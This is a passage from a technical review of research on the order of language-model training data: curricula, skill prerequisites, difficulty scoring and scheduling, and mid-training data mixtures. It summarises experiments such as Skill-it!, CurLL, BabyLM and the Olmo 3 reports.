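In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the earlier step in learning instead of blocking it. They trained transformers with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. The wording of the biographies varied, and the test used sentences the model had not seen about that person. The name and the type of attribute always came before the answer, so the loss on the answer measured whether the model knew the fact.

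The models first learned which answers were possible. With 200 equally common universities, that knowledge alone gives a loss of $\ln 200 = 5.3$. The loss then stayed there for a time almost proportional to the number of people before the models started to learn who had studied where. During this plateau, the models developed attention patterns that carry information from the person's name to the position where they predict the answer. Before these patterns exist, the correction after a wrong answer spreads over irrelevant words and barely reaches the name.

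To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues trained one model and saved its checkpoints. They then trained a second model from the same starting weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those of a checkpoint. When the checkpoint came from after the first model's plateau, the second model had no plateau. This is much stronger evidence for a prerequisite than any learning curve, because supplying the attention patterns removed the delay.

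Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 instead made learning slower than untrained patterns did. At that stage, the models direct attention to words that identify the attribute, such as "university", and away from the name. So the first thing the models learned did not help with the second, at least as far as attention was concerned, even though it came first in every run.

All the facts use the same recall mechanism, so a model can learn it from a few people and then use it for everyone. Zucchet and colleagues made some people more common than others, with the $i$-th person's frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The plateau was shortest for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the first person appears 25 times as often as the hundredth. But the model then learns the rare people slowly, so the best fixed distribution balances a shorter plateau against slower learning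 of rare people.

A model trained first on a subset of the people and then on everyone equally learned more than one trained on a fixed distribution for the same total number of steps, especially when there were many people to learn about. This supports the curriculum claim, although the early biographies were no easier than the later ones. They covered fewer people, so each person came up more often. Most of these comparisons used a single seed.

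The early phase seems to give models a lasting mechanism for recalling facts rather than lasting knowledge of the facts themselves. When the researchers trained finished models on facts about new people, the models lost much of their knowledge of the original people within a few hundred steps, but their attention patterns hardly changed.

### Prerequisites as savings in data

Learning one skill first can also make another easier to learn without being essential to it. *Skill-it! A data-driven skills framework for understanding and training language models*, by Mayee Chen, Roberts and colleagues, defines this relationship. A skill is a behaviour with its own training data, where training on some of the data lowers the loss on the rest. There is an edge from skill A to skill B if a model trained on equal amounts of data for A and B reaches a chosen loss on B with no more total data than a model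 trained only on data for B.

Suppose a model needs 10,000 examples of B when it trains on nothing else. If an even mixture of A and B gets it to the same loss after 8,000 examples, there is an edge, since 4,000 examples of A have replaced 6,000 of B. If the mixture takes 12,000 examples, there is no edge, even though the model needed only 6,000 examples of B. The definition compares the total number of examples, so a missing edge doesn't mean that A didn't help.

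One experiment used puzzles such as "r = 1, y = not r, b = not y", where each skill is finding the value of the variable at a given position. In a branching version of the puzzle, a model trained only on skill 4 reached the target loss in 2,100 steps, while a model trained on an even mixture of skills 2 and 4 took 2,700. This counts as no edge from skill 2 to skill 4, even though the model trained on the mixture needed only 1,350 steps' worth of skill 4 data.

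In the unbranched puzzle, training on the first three skills together reached the target loss on skill 3 in 36% fewer steps than training on skill 3 alone. But the edges don't always follow the puzzle's logic. Skill 2 helped with skill 4, while skill 3, which comes directly before skill 4, made almost no difference. In three-digit addition, also training on the tens digit cut the steps needed to learn the ones digit by 32%, although the ones digit never depends on the tens. An edge therefore shows that data for one skill helped with another, but the second skill may not logically require the first.

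Chen and colleagues also found a benefit on natural text. When they trained a model to generate questions in Spanish, replacing three quarters of its training data with equal parts of Spanish question answering, English question answering and English question generation lowered the loss by 4.1%.

Testing every pair is expensive, so for large sets of skills they used a shortcut. They trained a model briefly on one skill and drew an edge to every other skill whose loss fell. The share of pairs without an edge varied enormously:

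| Dataset | Each skill is | Pairs without an edge |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A type of instruction, such as "list" or "summarize" | 2.6% |
| Natural Instructions | A category of task, such as question generation | 57.3% |
| Pile of Law | A source of legal text | 96.1% |

These figures reflect how the researchers divided up the text as much as how models learn. The shortcut is also biased. If 150 steps of training on tax rulings make a model worse at predicting parliamentary debates, there is no edge, even if the two share a lot of vocabulary. Because the model had already been pretrained, it had probably learned most of what different kinds of legal text have in common.

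*Skill-it!* uses the graph to adjust the data mixture during training:

1. Estimate $w_{ij}$, the strength of the edge from skill $i$ to skill $j$.
2. Give each skill a starting share proportional to $\exp(\eta \sum_j w_{ij})$, so that skills that help many others get more data. The constant $\eta$ sets how strongly the shares react.
3. Train for one round on this mixture.
4. Measure the loss $L_j$ on every skill.
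5. Set each new share in proportion to $\exp(\eta \sum_j w_{ij}L_j)$, with the losses added up over the last few rounds, and go back to step 3.

Suppose A helps B with strength 0.5, B doesn't help A, each skill helps itself with strength 1, and $\eta$ is 0.5. Using only the latest round, the shares might develop like this:

| | Loss on A | Loss on B | A's share | A's share without the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
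| Start | | | 56% | 50% |
| After round 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 38% |
| After round 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 42% | 33% |

A still gets 42% of the data when the model has almost mastered it, because B remains difficult. This is sensible if more practice on A keeps helping with B but wasteful if A was only needed at the beginning, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these cases.

On the unbranched puzzle, the method reached an average accuracy of 99.3%, against 62.1% for random sampling. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the gap between the two methods came from an imbalance in the randomly sampled dataset, in which the fifth skill was five times as common as each of the first three, rather than from prerequisites. Giving all five skills equal shares, with no graph and no changes during training, reached 98.5%. Sorting the examples from easy to hard gave 85.4%, and sorting them from hard to easy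 gave 89.6%.

The pattern was similar on 23 task categories from Natural Instructions. The average loss was 2.17 with random sampling, 2.12 with equal shares and 2.10 with *Skill-it!*, and the difference between the last two is smaller than the variation between runs. Chen and colleagues also used the method to choose a fixed mixture of general text for training a 3-billion-parameter model on 3 billion more tokens. The model scored 64.4% on average, compared with 64.3% with equal shares. *Aioli* (Chen, 2024) later found that no existing method for choosing data mixtures consistently beat stratified sampling. The edges in the graph may well be real, but using them has improved little on a balanced mixture.

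### When a model can skip the parts

Shuffling pretraining data changes the order of documents but not the order within each one, so a model still reads textbook chapters that usually introduce the parts of a method before combining them. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues studied this kind of order in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025), using small transformers and sequences of 24 worked examples. The two simple tasks were to find the remainder when $a^x$ or $b^x$ is divided by 59, and the composite task was to find the remainder when $b^{a^x}$ is divided by 59. With $a = 2$, $b = 6$ and $x = 2$, the simple answers are 4 and 36, and the composite answer is 57, the remainder of $6^4 = 1{,}296$. The sequences never state $a$ and $b$, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

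In the ordered sequences, examples of both simple tasks came before examples of the composite task. The comparison models were trained on the same kinds of examples with the same weight in the loss, but each of their sequences contained only one task. Models trained on ordered sequences made far fewer mistakes on the first composite problem in a sequence, even for new combinations of $a$ and $b$.

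Whether the models relied on the simple tasks to solve the composite one depended on the proportion of examples of each. With ten examples of each simple task and four of the composite, the models learned the simple tasks first and the composite one soon after. When Lee and colleagues then gave them composite problems whose $a$ and $b$ didn't match the earlier examples, the models failed, so they had been relying on the simple tasks. With four examples of each simple task and sixteen of the composite, the models learned the composite task before the simple ones, by working out the pattern directly from the composite examples. They still needed the simple tasks to solve the first composite problem in a sequence, when they had no composite examples to learn from.

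The same task can therefore have a prerequisite under one training mixture and none under another. This may help explain why composite tasks emerged no earlier than both their parts in only 54 of 76 cases in the checkpoint study. If the training text contains many examples of the whole task, a model may never need to build it from its parts.

Models do not always combine the basic skills they have learned. *Laying the Foundation First?* (2024) reports that training on basic skills did not by itself carry over to complex tasks, and that models needed a second stage of training to apply those skills. By contrast, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found an artificial task where networks sometimes needed broad training data to learn a narrow skill, because simpler skills served as steps towards it, much as in staircase functions.

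### A school curriculum for a small model

In *CurLL*, Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set of skills from a US framework for early childhood and the Cambridge curriculum for primary schools. It has five stages, one for children up to age five and one for each of the next four years. It contains 32 skills, such as mathematics, and 128 sub-skills, such as counting, though these totals count many subjects more than once because they recur across stages. The language model Gemma 3 27B wrote 23.4 billion tokens of stories, questions and answers to teach these skills. It also labeled which abilities were prerequisites for others and graded the trained models' answers.

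Kalyan and colleagues trained models with 135 million parameters on single stages, on several stages shuffled together, and on the stages in order. These are the scores out of 5 for following instructions:

| Training | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 4 only | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| All stages, shuffled | 4.16 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.46 | 3.72 |
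| All stages, in order | 3.73 | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.67 |

Compared with the shuffled model, the ordered model did best on the stage it had just finished and worst on the one it had finished longest ago. The shuffled model was slightly ahead on average. Most of the effect seems to come from recency, as in the earlier example where moving an encyclopedia into the second half of training raised the model's score on the encyclopedia's facts.

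Kalyan and colleagues argue that the order also improved generalization to later stages. After stages 0 to 2, the ordered model scored 3.47 on stage 3, which it had not seen, while the shuffled model scored 3.34. But the ordered model had just trained on stage 2, whose text is probably the most similar to stage 3. Kalyan and colleagues do not report a run with the stages reversed, which would help separate the benefit of starting with easy text from that of finishing with similar text.

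There is better evidence that the earlier stages helped at all. The model trained on every stage scored 3.78 on stage 4, while the model trained only on stage 4 scored 3.55. The difference shows what the earlier text added, but not whether it was a good use of tokens, because the first model trained on more than three times as many. The model trained only on stage 4 still did reasonably well on that stage, so it didn't need separate text for younger children first.

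The ordered models forgot physical development from stage 0 and digital literacy from stage 1 the most. Few later abilities depend on these in the skill graph, so Kalyan and colleagues suggest that later training gave the models little practice in them. That may be right, but the same forgetting could occur if later stages contained less text on these subjects, regardless of which skills depend on which. The graph is based on a language model's judgement of short descriptions and includes some obvious errors, such as an English skill from stage 2 listed as a prerequisite for a science skill from stage 1. To test the graph, researchers would have to remove a supposed prerequisite and retrain the models.

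### From small models to web text

Apart from some of the *Skill-it!* runs, the models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. A bigger problem for applying the results to web-scale pretraining is that the designed tasks give a model few ways to compensate for a missing skill. A model can learn an invented person's university only from that person's biographies, whereas information about a real university appears on the web in many forms.

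*Rewriting History* (2025) describes pretraining experiments on more realistic data that added or removed documents relevant to particular facts. Models were generally less likely to learn a fact when relevant documents were removed and more likely to learn it when they were added. But some models learned facts whose documents had been removed, and others failed to learn facts despite the extra documents. If removing a single fact is this hard, removing a broad skill such as subtraction from web text must be much harder.

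*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence at a larger scale. It covers several skills, including judging king safety in chess and, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text, naming countries' capitals. Withholding the training data for a skill delayed it by a predictable amount, and progress on the rest of the data made up for part of what was missing. When the withheld data returned, the model needed only a small fraction of the examples that a new model would have needed. Other learning clearly caused this reduction, which is the kind that *Skill-it!* tries to measure. But the comparison measures the combined effect of all the other training data, so it doesn't identify a particular prerequisite. If many kinds of text can substitute for each other, most skills in web text may not depend on any one prerequisite.

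The findings about shared mechanisms seem the most likely to carry over to ordinary pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues saw the same three phases in models of up to 400 million parameters and in a recurrent architecture, and large models appear to recall facts in a similar way. The gain from their warm-up will probably be smaller in ordinary pretraining, because web text mentions some people and places far more often than others, so a shuffled run already includes something like the warm-up. A plateau that takes up much of a short experiment would also be a tiny part of a run with trillions of tokens.

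Skill graphs are harder to scale up. Testing every pair of the 91 small tasks from the checkpoint study would take 4,095 mixed training runs, and the results might change with the data mixture, as they did for Lee and colleagues.

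## Sorting the training text from easy to hard

Kalyan and colleagues knew which school stage each passage belonged to because a language model had written it for that stage. Ordinary web pages aren't labeled by school stage. To build a curriculum from them, developers need a difficulty score that a program can calculate for any text and a rule for turning the scores into a training schedule. *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (2026), a survey of the field, calls these a difficulty function and a scheduler.

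### How researchers score difficulty

Many scores come from research on human readers. Flesch Reading Ease, for instance, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

$$206.8 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Text with 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word scores 87 on the Flesch reading ease scale, while text with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores 21. Age-of-acquisition scores average the ages at which people typically learn the words in a passage. Word-frequency scores often use the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. A word that occurs once per thousand words has a Zipf value of 6, and one that occurs once per million has a value of 3.

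Other scores use simple statistics or a model's predictions. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, the largest study of curricula for pretraining, used six scores:

| Score | A passage counts as easy if |
|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | its sentences and words are short |
| MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity | it keeps repeating the same words |
| Compression ratio | a file-compression program can shrink it a lot |
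| Fertility | most of its words are single tokens |
| Number of tokens | it is short |
| Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss | a simple language model predicts it well |

They chose these from 15 candidates by checking how similarly each pair ranked the training text. The readability formulas ranked it almost identically, but perplexity and fertility were nearly unrelated to most of the other scores. "Difficulty" therefore covers several properties, and if sorting by one score fails, that is only weak evidence that sorting by the others will fail too.

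All six scores are fixed before training, so computing them takes little time and money. Scoring 10 billion tokens took at most half an hour on one large machine and cost less than two dollars, while training a small model on them took about 84 GPU-hours. A score can instead depend on the model being trained, for example by using its current loss on each passage, but then the ranking has to be updated as the model learns. Loss also can't distinguish advanced text from garbage, because a page of random characters will always have a high loss, however much the model has learned beforehand.

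### From scores to a schedule

The simplest schedule sorts everything and goes through it once. A paced schedule divides the text into groups of similar difficulty, samples at random within each group and moves from easy groups to hard ones. Zhang and colleagues used ten groups and three kinds of pacing. Under quadratic pacing, group $k$ out of $N$ gets

$$t_k = T\,\frac{k^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} j^2}$$

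of the $T$ training tokens. Inverse quadratic pacing reverses these shares, and linear pacing gives every group the same amount. For a run of 10 billion tokens, that means:

| Pacing | Easiest group | Fifth group | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Quadratic | 0.03 billion | 0.65 billion | 2.6 billion |
| Inverse quadratic | 2.6 billion | 0.94 billion | 0.03 billion |

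With quadratic pacing, more than a quarter of the text the model reads comes from the hardest tenth of the data, so a gain over random sampling might come from the choice of text rather than its order. Linear pacing doesn't have this problem.

An interleaved schedule goes from easy to hard text many times. Zhang and colleagues used ten cycles of a billion tokens, each with 100 million tokens from every difficulty group. Training therefore included hard text in the first billion tokens and easy text in the last billion.

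### Early results and the BabyLM competitions

Campos (2021), in *Curriculum learning for language modeling*, trained ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, on two collections of Wikipedia articles with about 2.5 million and 104 million tokens. The model drew its examples from a pool that at first held only easy passages and then grew. Campos tried six linguistic measures of difficulty, such as sentence length, and one curriculum with difficulty assigned at random. In another control, the new sampling program had the whole pool available from the start. Scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, were:

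| Training | Smaller collection | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's original random sampling | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| New program, whole pool from the start | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| New program, random difficulty | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| New program, best linguistic measure | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On the smaller collection, most of the curricula's apparent advantage over ordinary training occurs even without a curriculum. It must come from the sampling program, which also padded short passages and could pick the same passage repeatedly. On the larger collection, ordinary training did best.

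The experiment is weak evidence against curricula too, because models trained with the new program were much worse at predicting text. On the smaller collection, perplexity was 151 with the original program and 770 with the new one, even with the whole pool available. The curricula did worse still. Campos suspected that the settings for how fast the pool grew were poor, but did not have the computing power to tune them for each measure.

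Many more attempts came from BabyLM, a series of competitions to train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first, held in 2023. Curricula were the most popular method, and 13 of the 31 teams tried one. Some sorted sentences by length, grammar or predictability. Others sorted whole sources, putting speech to children before Wikipedia, or let the vocabulary grow during training. Most found no consistent improvement, but one curriculum produced a significant gain. The team that won two of the three tracks instead changed how the model's layers connect. Another team won an award for negative results after testing a wide range of curricula against careful controls and finding no widespread benefit.

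Two years later, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that curricula were again the most common approach, while the best entries used new architectures or training objectives.

Leaderboards are a poor test of curricula because the entries differ in many ways at once. In *Active Curriculum Language Modeling over a Hybrid Pre-training Method*, Fysikoudi, Loáiciga and Sayeed chose training examples by how well the model predicted them. They beat the official baseline on several tasks, but they had also tuned the batch size and the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison. The winning model in its language-understanding track, which has 14 million parameters, scored 60.99 with a curriculum and 59.70 without it, a real but modest gain.

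### Sorting by what helps the model

If scores based on human readers rarely work, the reason may be that they measure the wrong kind of difficulty. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, replaced them with a score based on the model's own gradients. They first trained a model in random order and saved its checkpoints. At each checkpoint $w_t$, they compared the gradient for a passage $z$ with the average gradient for the whole dataset:

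$$\phi_t(z) = \nabla \ell(w_t,z)\cdot \mathbb{E}_{z'}\!\left[\nabla \ell(w_t,z')\right],$$

after rescaling the gradients so that their size would matter less. If the two point in the same direction, a small step that lowers the loss on this passage also lowers it on typical text. A high score therefore marks a typical passage and a low score an outlier. They trained 84 small models on 10-million-word datasets, with 14 orders, three datasets and two architectures.

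Several of these orders beat random order by a wide margin. On one dataset, average accuracy rose from 51.2% to 59.2% for RoBERTa, the model that fills in hidden words. But sorting from high influence to low worked about as well as sorting from low to high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that easy text must come first. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from putting passages with similar influence in the same batch.

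In the comparison runs, which used random order, Llama's loss on unseen text was higher at the end of training than at the start on two of the three datasets, so those runs had probably gone wrong. On the third, the curriculum that worked best for RoBERTa raised Llama's accuracy by only 0.4 points. A curriculum may help a failing run on a tiny dataset without helping one that is training normally. These models also went through their text up to ten times, so unlike a model in ordinary pretraining, they had several chances to learn what they had missed.

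### Two hundred models and the case for a warm-up

Zhang and colleagues used a setup much closer to ordinary pretraining. Most of their models had 0.5 billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text. They mainly measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks, including PIQA and HellaSwag.

Up to about 4 billion tokens, the models trained on fully sorted text did better than the random baseline with every score except Flesch Reading Ease. The lead then shrank, and most of the curves converged by the end. The best result from sorting by lexical diversity was still 1.8% above the baseline's best. Sorting by perplexity made the model worse late in training, probably because much of the least predictable web text is noise.

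Unlike all the other runs, the Flesch runs started below the baseline, improved steadily and, with quadratic pacing, finished 1.6% above it. A high Flesch score means easy text, and the paper describes sorting by ascending score. If Zhang and colleagues didn't reverse the scale, these models trained on the hardest text first. That would explain the slow start, and it would make one of the paper's best curricula evidence for sorting from hard to easy.

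The other schedules gave gains only for some scores. With linear pacing by compression ratio, the model reached the baseline's best accuracy in 39.5% fewer steps. With an interleaved schedule, compression ratio gave an accuracy 2.2% above the baseline, but four of the six scores gave no advantage. Overall, Zhang and colleagues report savings of 18% to 45% of the training steps. The 45% figure is for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best accuracy, and a saving in steps doesn't show which model is better at the end of training.

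The most consistent gains came when they used a curriculum only as a warm-up and then continued on shuffled text:

| Parameters | Score used for the warm-up | Warm-up tokens | Total tokens | Gain over random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Lexical diversity | 10 billion | 20 billion | 2.6% |
| 0.5 billion | Number of tokens | 10 billion | 20 billion | 2.2% |
| 0.5 billion | Flesch Reading Ease | 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.5% |
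| 1 billion | Flesch Reading Ease | 20 billion | 30 billion | 3.2% |
| 1 billion | Lexical diversity | 20 billion | 30 billion | 2.1% |
| 3 billion | Lexical diversity | 20 billion | 40 billion | 2.0% |

The gain in the first row rises from 2.6% to 3.5%, the paper's headline figure, if training continues from the warm-up's best checkpoint instead of its last. Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark scores favours the curriculum, so 2.6% is fairer. A run extended from the best checkpoint to 100 billion tokens was still about 3.1 percentage points ahead.

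A warm-up may work better than full sorting because the model finishes on the normal mixture rather than on the most unusual text. The *CurLL* experiments showed how much a model's scores depend on what it read last. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, found something similar when fine-tuning pretrained models. Going from easy to hard worked best for Sudoku, where training on hard puzzles kept improving the model on easy ones too. It worked worst for code, where training on hard problems helped much less with easy ones.

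Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their curricula helped only by leaving out bad text. They took three runs that had peaked before the end, shuffled the text each had used up to its peak, and trained new models on it. The new models beat the random baseline but did worse than the sorted runs. So part of the gain came from postponing the hardest text until after the peak, and part from the order itself.

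The size of the gains is harder to judge. A 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens averaged 46.5% on the eight benchmarks, where guessing would give about 41%, and it did worse than guessing on three of them. A gain of 2.6% amounts to 1.2 percentage points if it is relative, but if it means percentage points, it is almost half of the model's margin over chance. Zhang and colleagues repeated six of their best curricula with new samples of text and found the same pattern, but they did not repeat the warm-up runs. Still, the warm-up runs showed gains at every size, so luck is unlikely to explain all of them.

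### The same text in four orders

Elgaar and Amiri trained for much longer, 300 billion tokens, and gave every model the same passages. For Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, they tested four orders: random, by age of acquisition, by word frequency, and by verb variation. Verb variation is the number of different verbs in a passage divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. At 1 billion parameters, they had the resources to test only random order and verb variation.

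Elgaar and Amiri fitted one hidden Markov model to the 14-million-parameter runs in all four orders, with five states as in the *PolyPythias* study. As far as one can tell from this method, the order of the text changed how long the model spent in each phase of training but not the sequence of phases.

The order did affect particular abilities. The table shows final accuracy on two BLiMP tests, in which guessing scores 50%. In the first, a model should prefer "She found the vase that he dropped" to "She found what he dropped the vase". In the second, it should prefer "No boy ate more than two apples" to "No boy ate at least two apples".

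| Parameters | First test: random | First test: verb variation | Second test: random | Second test: frequency | Second test: verb variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 42.4% | 54.6% | 61.9% | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| 31 million | 55.5% | 74.2% | 63.1% | 62.6% | 47.4% |
| 70 million | 63.9% | 77.5% | 75.5% | 43.8% | 71.5% |
| 160 million | 75.0% | 76.2% | 95.3% | 80.5% | 77.6% |
| 410 million | 83.7% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 89.1% | 86.6% |

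On average, sorting by verb variation gained 9 points on the first test but lost 13 on the second, where sorting by frequency lost 14. At 410 million parameters, the gain and both losses had disappeared. Elgaar and Amiri chose these tests because they showed large differences, so the results exaggerate the typical effect. Most of the larger models had only one run per order.

They proposed that sorting helps by making the training corrections more consistent. Each batch gives only an estimate of the correction that would lower the average loss over all text. The gradient noise scale compares the spread of these estimates with the size of the true correction:

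$$\mathcal{B} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G\rVert^2},$$

where $G$ is the average gradient and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance around it. If single examples vary 1,000 times as much as the squared length of the average, then averaging 1,000 of them leaves as much noise as signal.

Suppose a share $\rho$ of the text is hard and the rest is easy. With random sampling, the variance of the gradients is

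$$\sigma^2 = (1-\rho)\,v_{\text{easy}} + \rho\, v_{\text{hard}} + \rho(1-\rho)\,d^2,$$

where the two $v$ terms are the variances within each kind of text and $d$ is the distance between their average gradients. If the halves are equal, the variances are 2 and 6 and $d^2$ is 4, random sampling has a variance of 5 throughout. Sorted training has 2 in the first half and 6 in the second. Sorting therefore postpones most of the noise and removes only the part that comes from mixing the two kinds. Less noise isn't always better, either. A batch made up entirely of similar web pages would have very consistent gradients and teach the model little else.

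In models with up to 70 million parameters, random order tended to produce more gradient noise than sorted order, especially late in training. The difference was smaller and less consistent in larger models. Small models also had a problem with their last layer, which has to turn a few hundred numbers or fewer into probabilities for some 50,000 tokens. Late in training, a few directions can come to dominate that layer. This happened with random order in models with up to 160 million parameters, and their loss got worse again at the same time. The sorted runs largely avoided it. At 410 million parameters, the problem hardly appeared in any order, so sorting seems to have protected small models from a weakness that larger ones don't have.

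To test whether the direction of sorting matters, Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variation order for the 31-million-parameter model. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was lower for most of the run, and the late advantage over random order disappeared. This is better evidence that direction matters than the influence experiments provide, but it comes from one small model and doesn't show why.

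One reason for doubt is that the other two scores, verb variation and age of acquisition, separate the training text by domain, as word frequency does. Program code contains few verbs, so sorting by verb variation puts much of it early, and reversing the order moves it to the end. Medical abstracts score high on age of acquisition because of their vocabulary. Elgaar and Amiri point out that sorting within each domain, while keeping the mix of domains constant, would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of when each domain appears.

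### A 7-billion-parameter comparison

ZGCM-1, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Zhongguancun Academy in China, was trained on a curriculum that avoids part of this problem. Its developers sorted only the general text, by lexical complexity, and mixed in shuffled code and mathematics at constant shares. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares this schedule with random order, using the same data mixture and 10 billion tokens for each run. The measure is bits per byte, the loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, so lower is better.

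| Test material | Random order | Curriculum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.99 | 0.81 | −1.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| HellaSwag | 1.05 | 1.08 | +0.03 |
| ARC | 1.05 | 1.09 | +0.04 |
| MMLU | 1.03 | 1.12 | +0.09 |

The evaluation probably accounts for much of the large gap between the two code scores. Taken at face value, the gap would mean that the model gave the correct next byte a typical probability of 57% instead of 25%. But the developers did not sort the code, and both runs contained the same share of it, so the gain can't come from putting easy programs before hard ones. They also caution that the code figures show only a direction, because the evaluation samples were not matched as they were for mathematics. The score of 1.99 is also suspicious, since it is about twice as high as the scores for everything else, and code is usually easier to predict than prose.

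The curriculum run also left out passages with extreme complexity scores, which were mostly corrupted text, while the random run kept them. Even the small improvement in mathematics could therefore come from cleaner data. Scores fell slightly on all the general benchmarks, which are closest to the text that the developers did sort. This may be because the model had just read the most complex prose when the developers tested it, while the benchmarks use fairly plain language. The comparison doesn't support the idea that sorting a kind of text helps a model learn that kind.

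The developers still used the schedule for the first trillion tokens of the real model's training, then trained it on 3.2 trillion unsorted tokens. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' warm-up, but there is no full-length run in random order to compare it with.

### What is easy for a model

The ZGCM-1 developers left code and mathematics unsorted because their score failed badly on both. A program that builds a grid of tiles scored among the easiest 0.01% of code, and a two-line script that loads a file scored among the hardest 0.01%. In mathematics, a one-line statement that $(a+b)+c = a+(b+c)$ scored near the hard end. Such a formula rates a short text with few repeated words as complex, however simple its content.

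Passages with more common words are easier for people but can be harder for models. Elgaar and Amiri found that such passages had a higher loss, with a correlation of 0.73, so their frequency order began with the rarest words. Much of this effect comes from code, which is full of strings that no word list contains but follows strict patterns that a model can predict. Age of acquisition matches the model's difficulty better, with a correlation of 0.62 between a passage's score and its loss, but it also rates many code passages as easy because they contain few listed words. Both scores can put junk at the hard end, such as lists of insurance keywords or long repetitions of the letter A.

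Sorting by a model's loss doesn't solve the problem, as the perplexity runs showed. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a passage, but designing a curriculum requires knowing how much the model would gain from reading it now. A model may learn a lot from a page of code even if its loss on that page is low. The influence score comes closer to measuring this gain, but sorting by it worked about equally well in both directions.

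Nobody yet knows whether any benefit survives at scale. The warm-up gains extend to 3 billion parameters in one run and to 100 billion tokens in another, but both runs used a constant learning rate, whereas most developers lower it towards the end. In Elgaar and Amiri's longer runs, the differences had mostly faded at 410 million parameters and remained small at 1 billion. These results don't directly contradict the warm-up gains, because Elgaar and Amiri sorted the whole run and never tested a warm-up. A small lasting gain from a sorted start is therefore plausible for large models, but nobody has shown it for a model trained on trillions of tokens. The gain might well be small because the parity proofs rely on easy examples being extremely rare, while ordinary web text has plenty of simple sentences.

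## Changing the data mixture during training

Large developers usually change the data mixture once or a few times during a training run, rather than sorting individual passages. Web pages make up most of the data for most of the run. In the mid-training stage that follows, mathematics, code and carefully chosen text make up a much larger share.

### Mid-training in practice

*Olmo 3* gives an unusually complete account of its training stages. The main stage used 5.93 trillion tokens of natural text. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens, much of it synthetic text that other language models wrote or rewrote. The developers then added a short third stage with long documents.

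| Kind of text | Main stage | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 27.5% |
| Academic documents | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 19.2% |
| Questions and answers | none | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning | none | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | none | 6.1% |

The previous generation, OLMo 2, followed a similar plan. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.9 trillion of its 4.05 trillion tokens in the first stage.

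Several reports describe the same shift away from web text. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), web text makes up 70% of the first 6.4 trillion tokens, 26% of the next 1.4 trillion, 12% of the next 220 billion and 10% of the last 140 billion. *Think Twice* (2026), which describes the Metis-1.6 models, divides 805 billion tokens into three phases. The first 69% is broad web text, books, scientific articles and code. The next 26% has more mathematics, science and software engineering, and the last 5% includes formal proofs, competition mathematics and reference documentation. *Motif 3* (2026) also reports changing the mixture over about 12.5 trillion tokens.

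Developers agree much less on what should replace the web pages. The mid-training mixture in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is 45% coding, 30% science and mathematics, 15% general knowledge and 10% text kept from pretraining. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a 60-billion-token stage is about 40% logic and reasoning, 30% coding and agent tasks, and 30% general chat. In A.X K2, the share of code fell from 8.3% in the first stage to 3.0% in the last. But most developers keep some ordinary text in the mixture until the end. In *ZGCM-1*, text from pretraining makes up 13% of the first mid-training stage and 9% of the last.

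Developers choose these mixtures largely by testing them. The Olmo 3 team typically tested a new dataset by further training a pretrained model on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of web text while lowering the learning rate. They compared the result with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. For example, multiple-choice questions based on Reddit discussions raised the MMLU score by 3 points more than web text alone. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the developers compared four complete mixtures and chose the only one that improved every benchmark. Other developers start from a mixture that already works. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the developers trained three models on three variants of Olmo 3's mid-training data, then averaged the models' weights.

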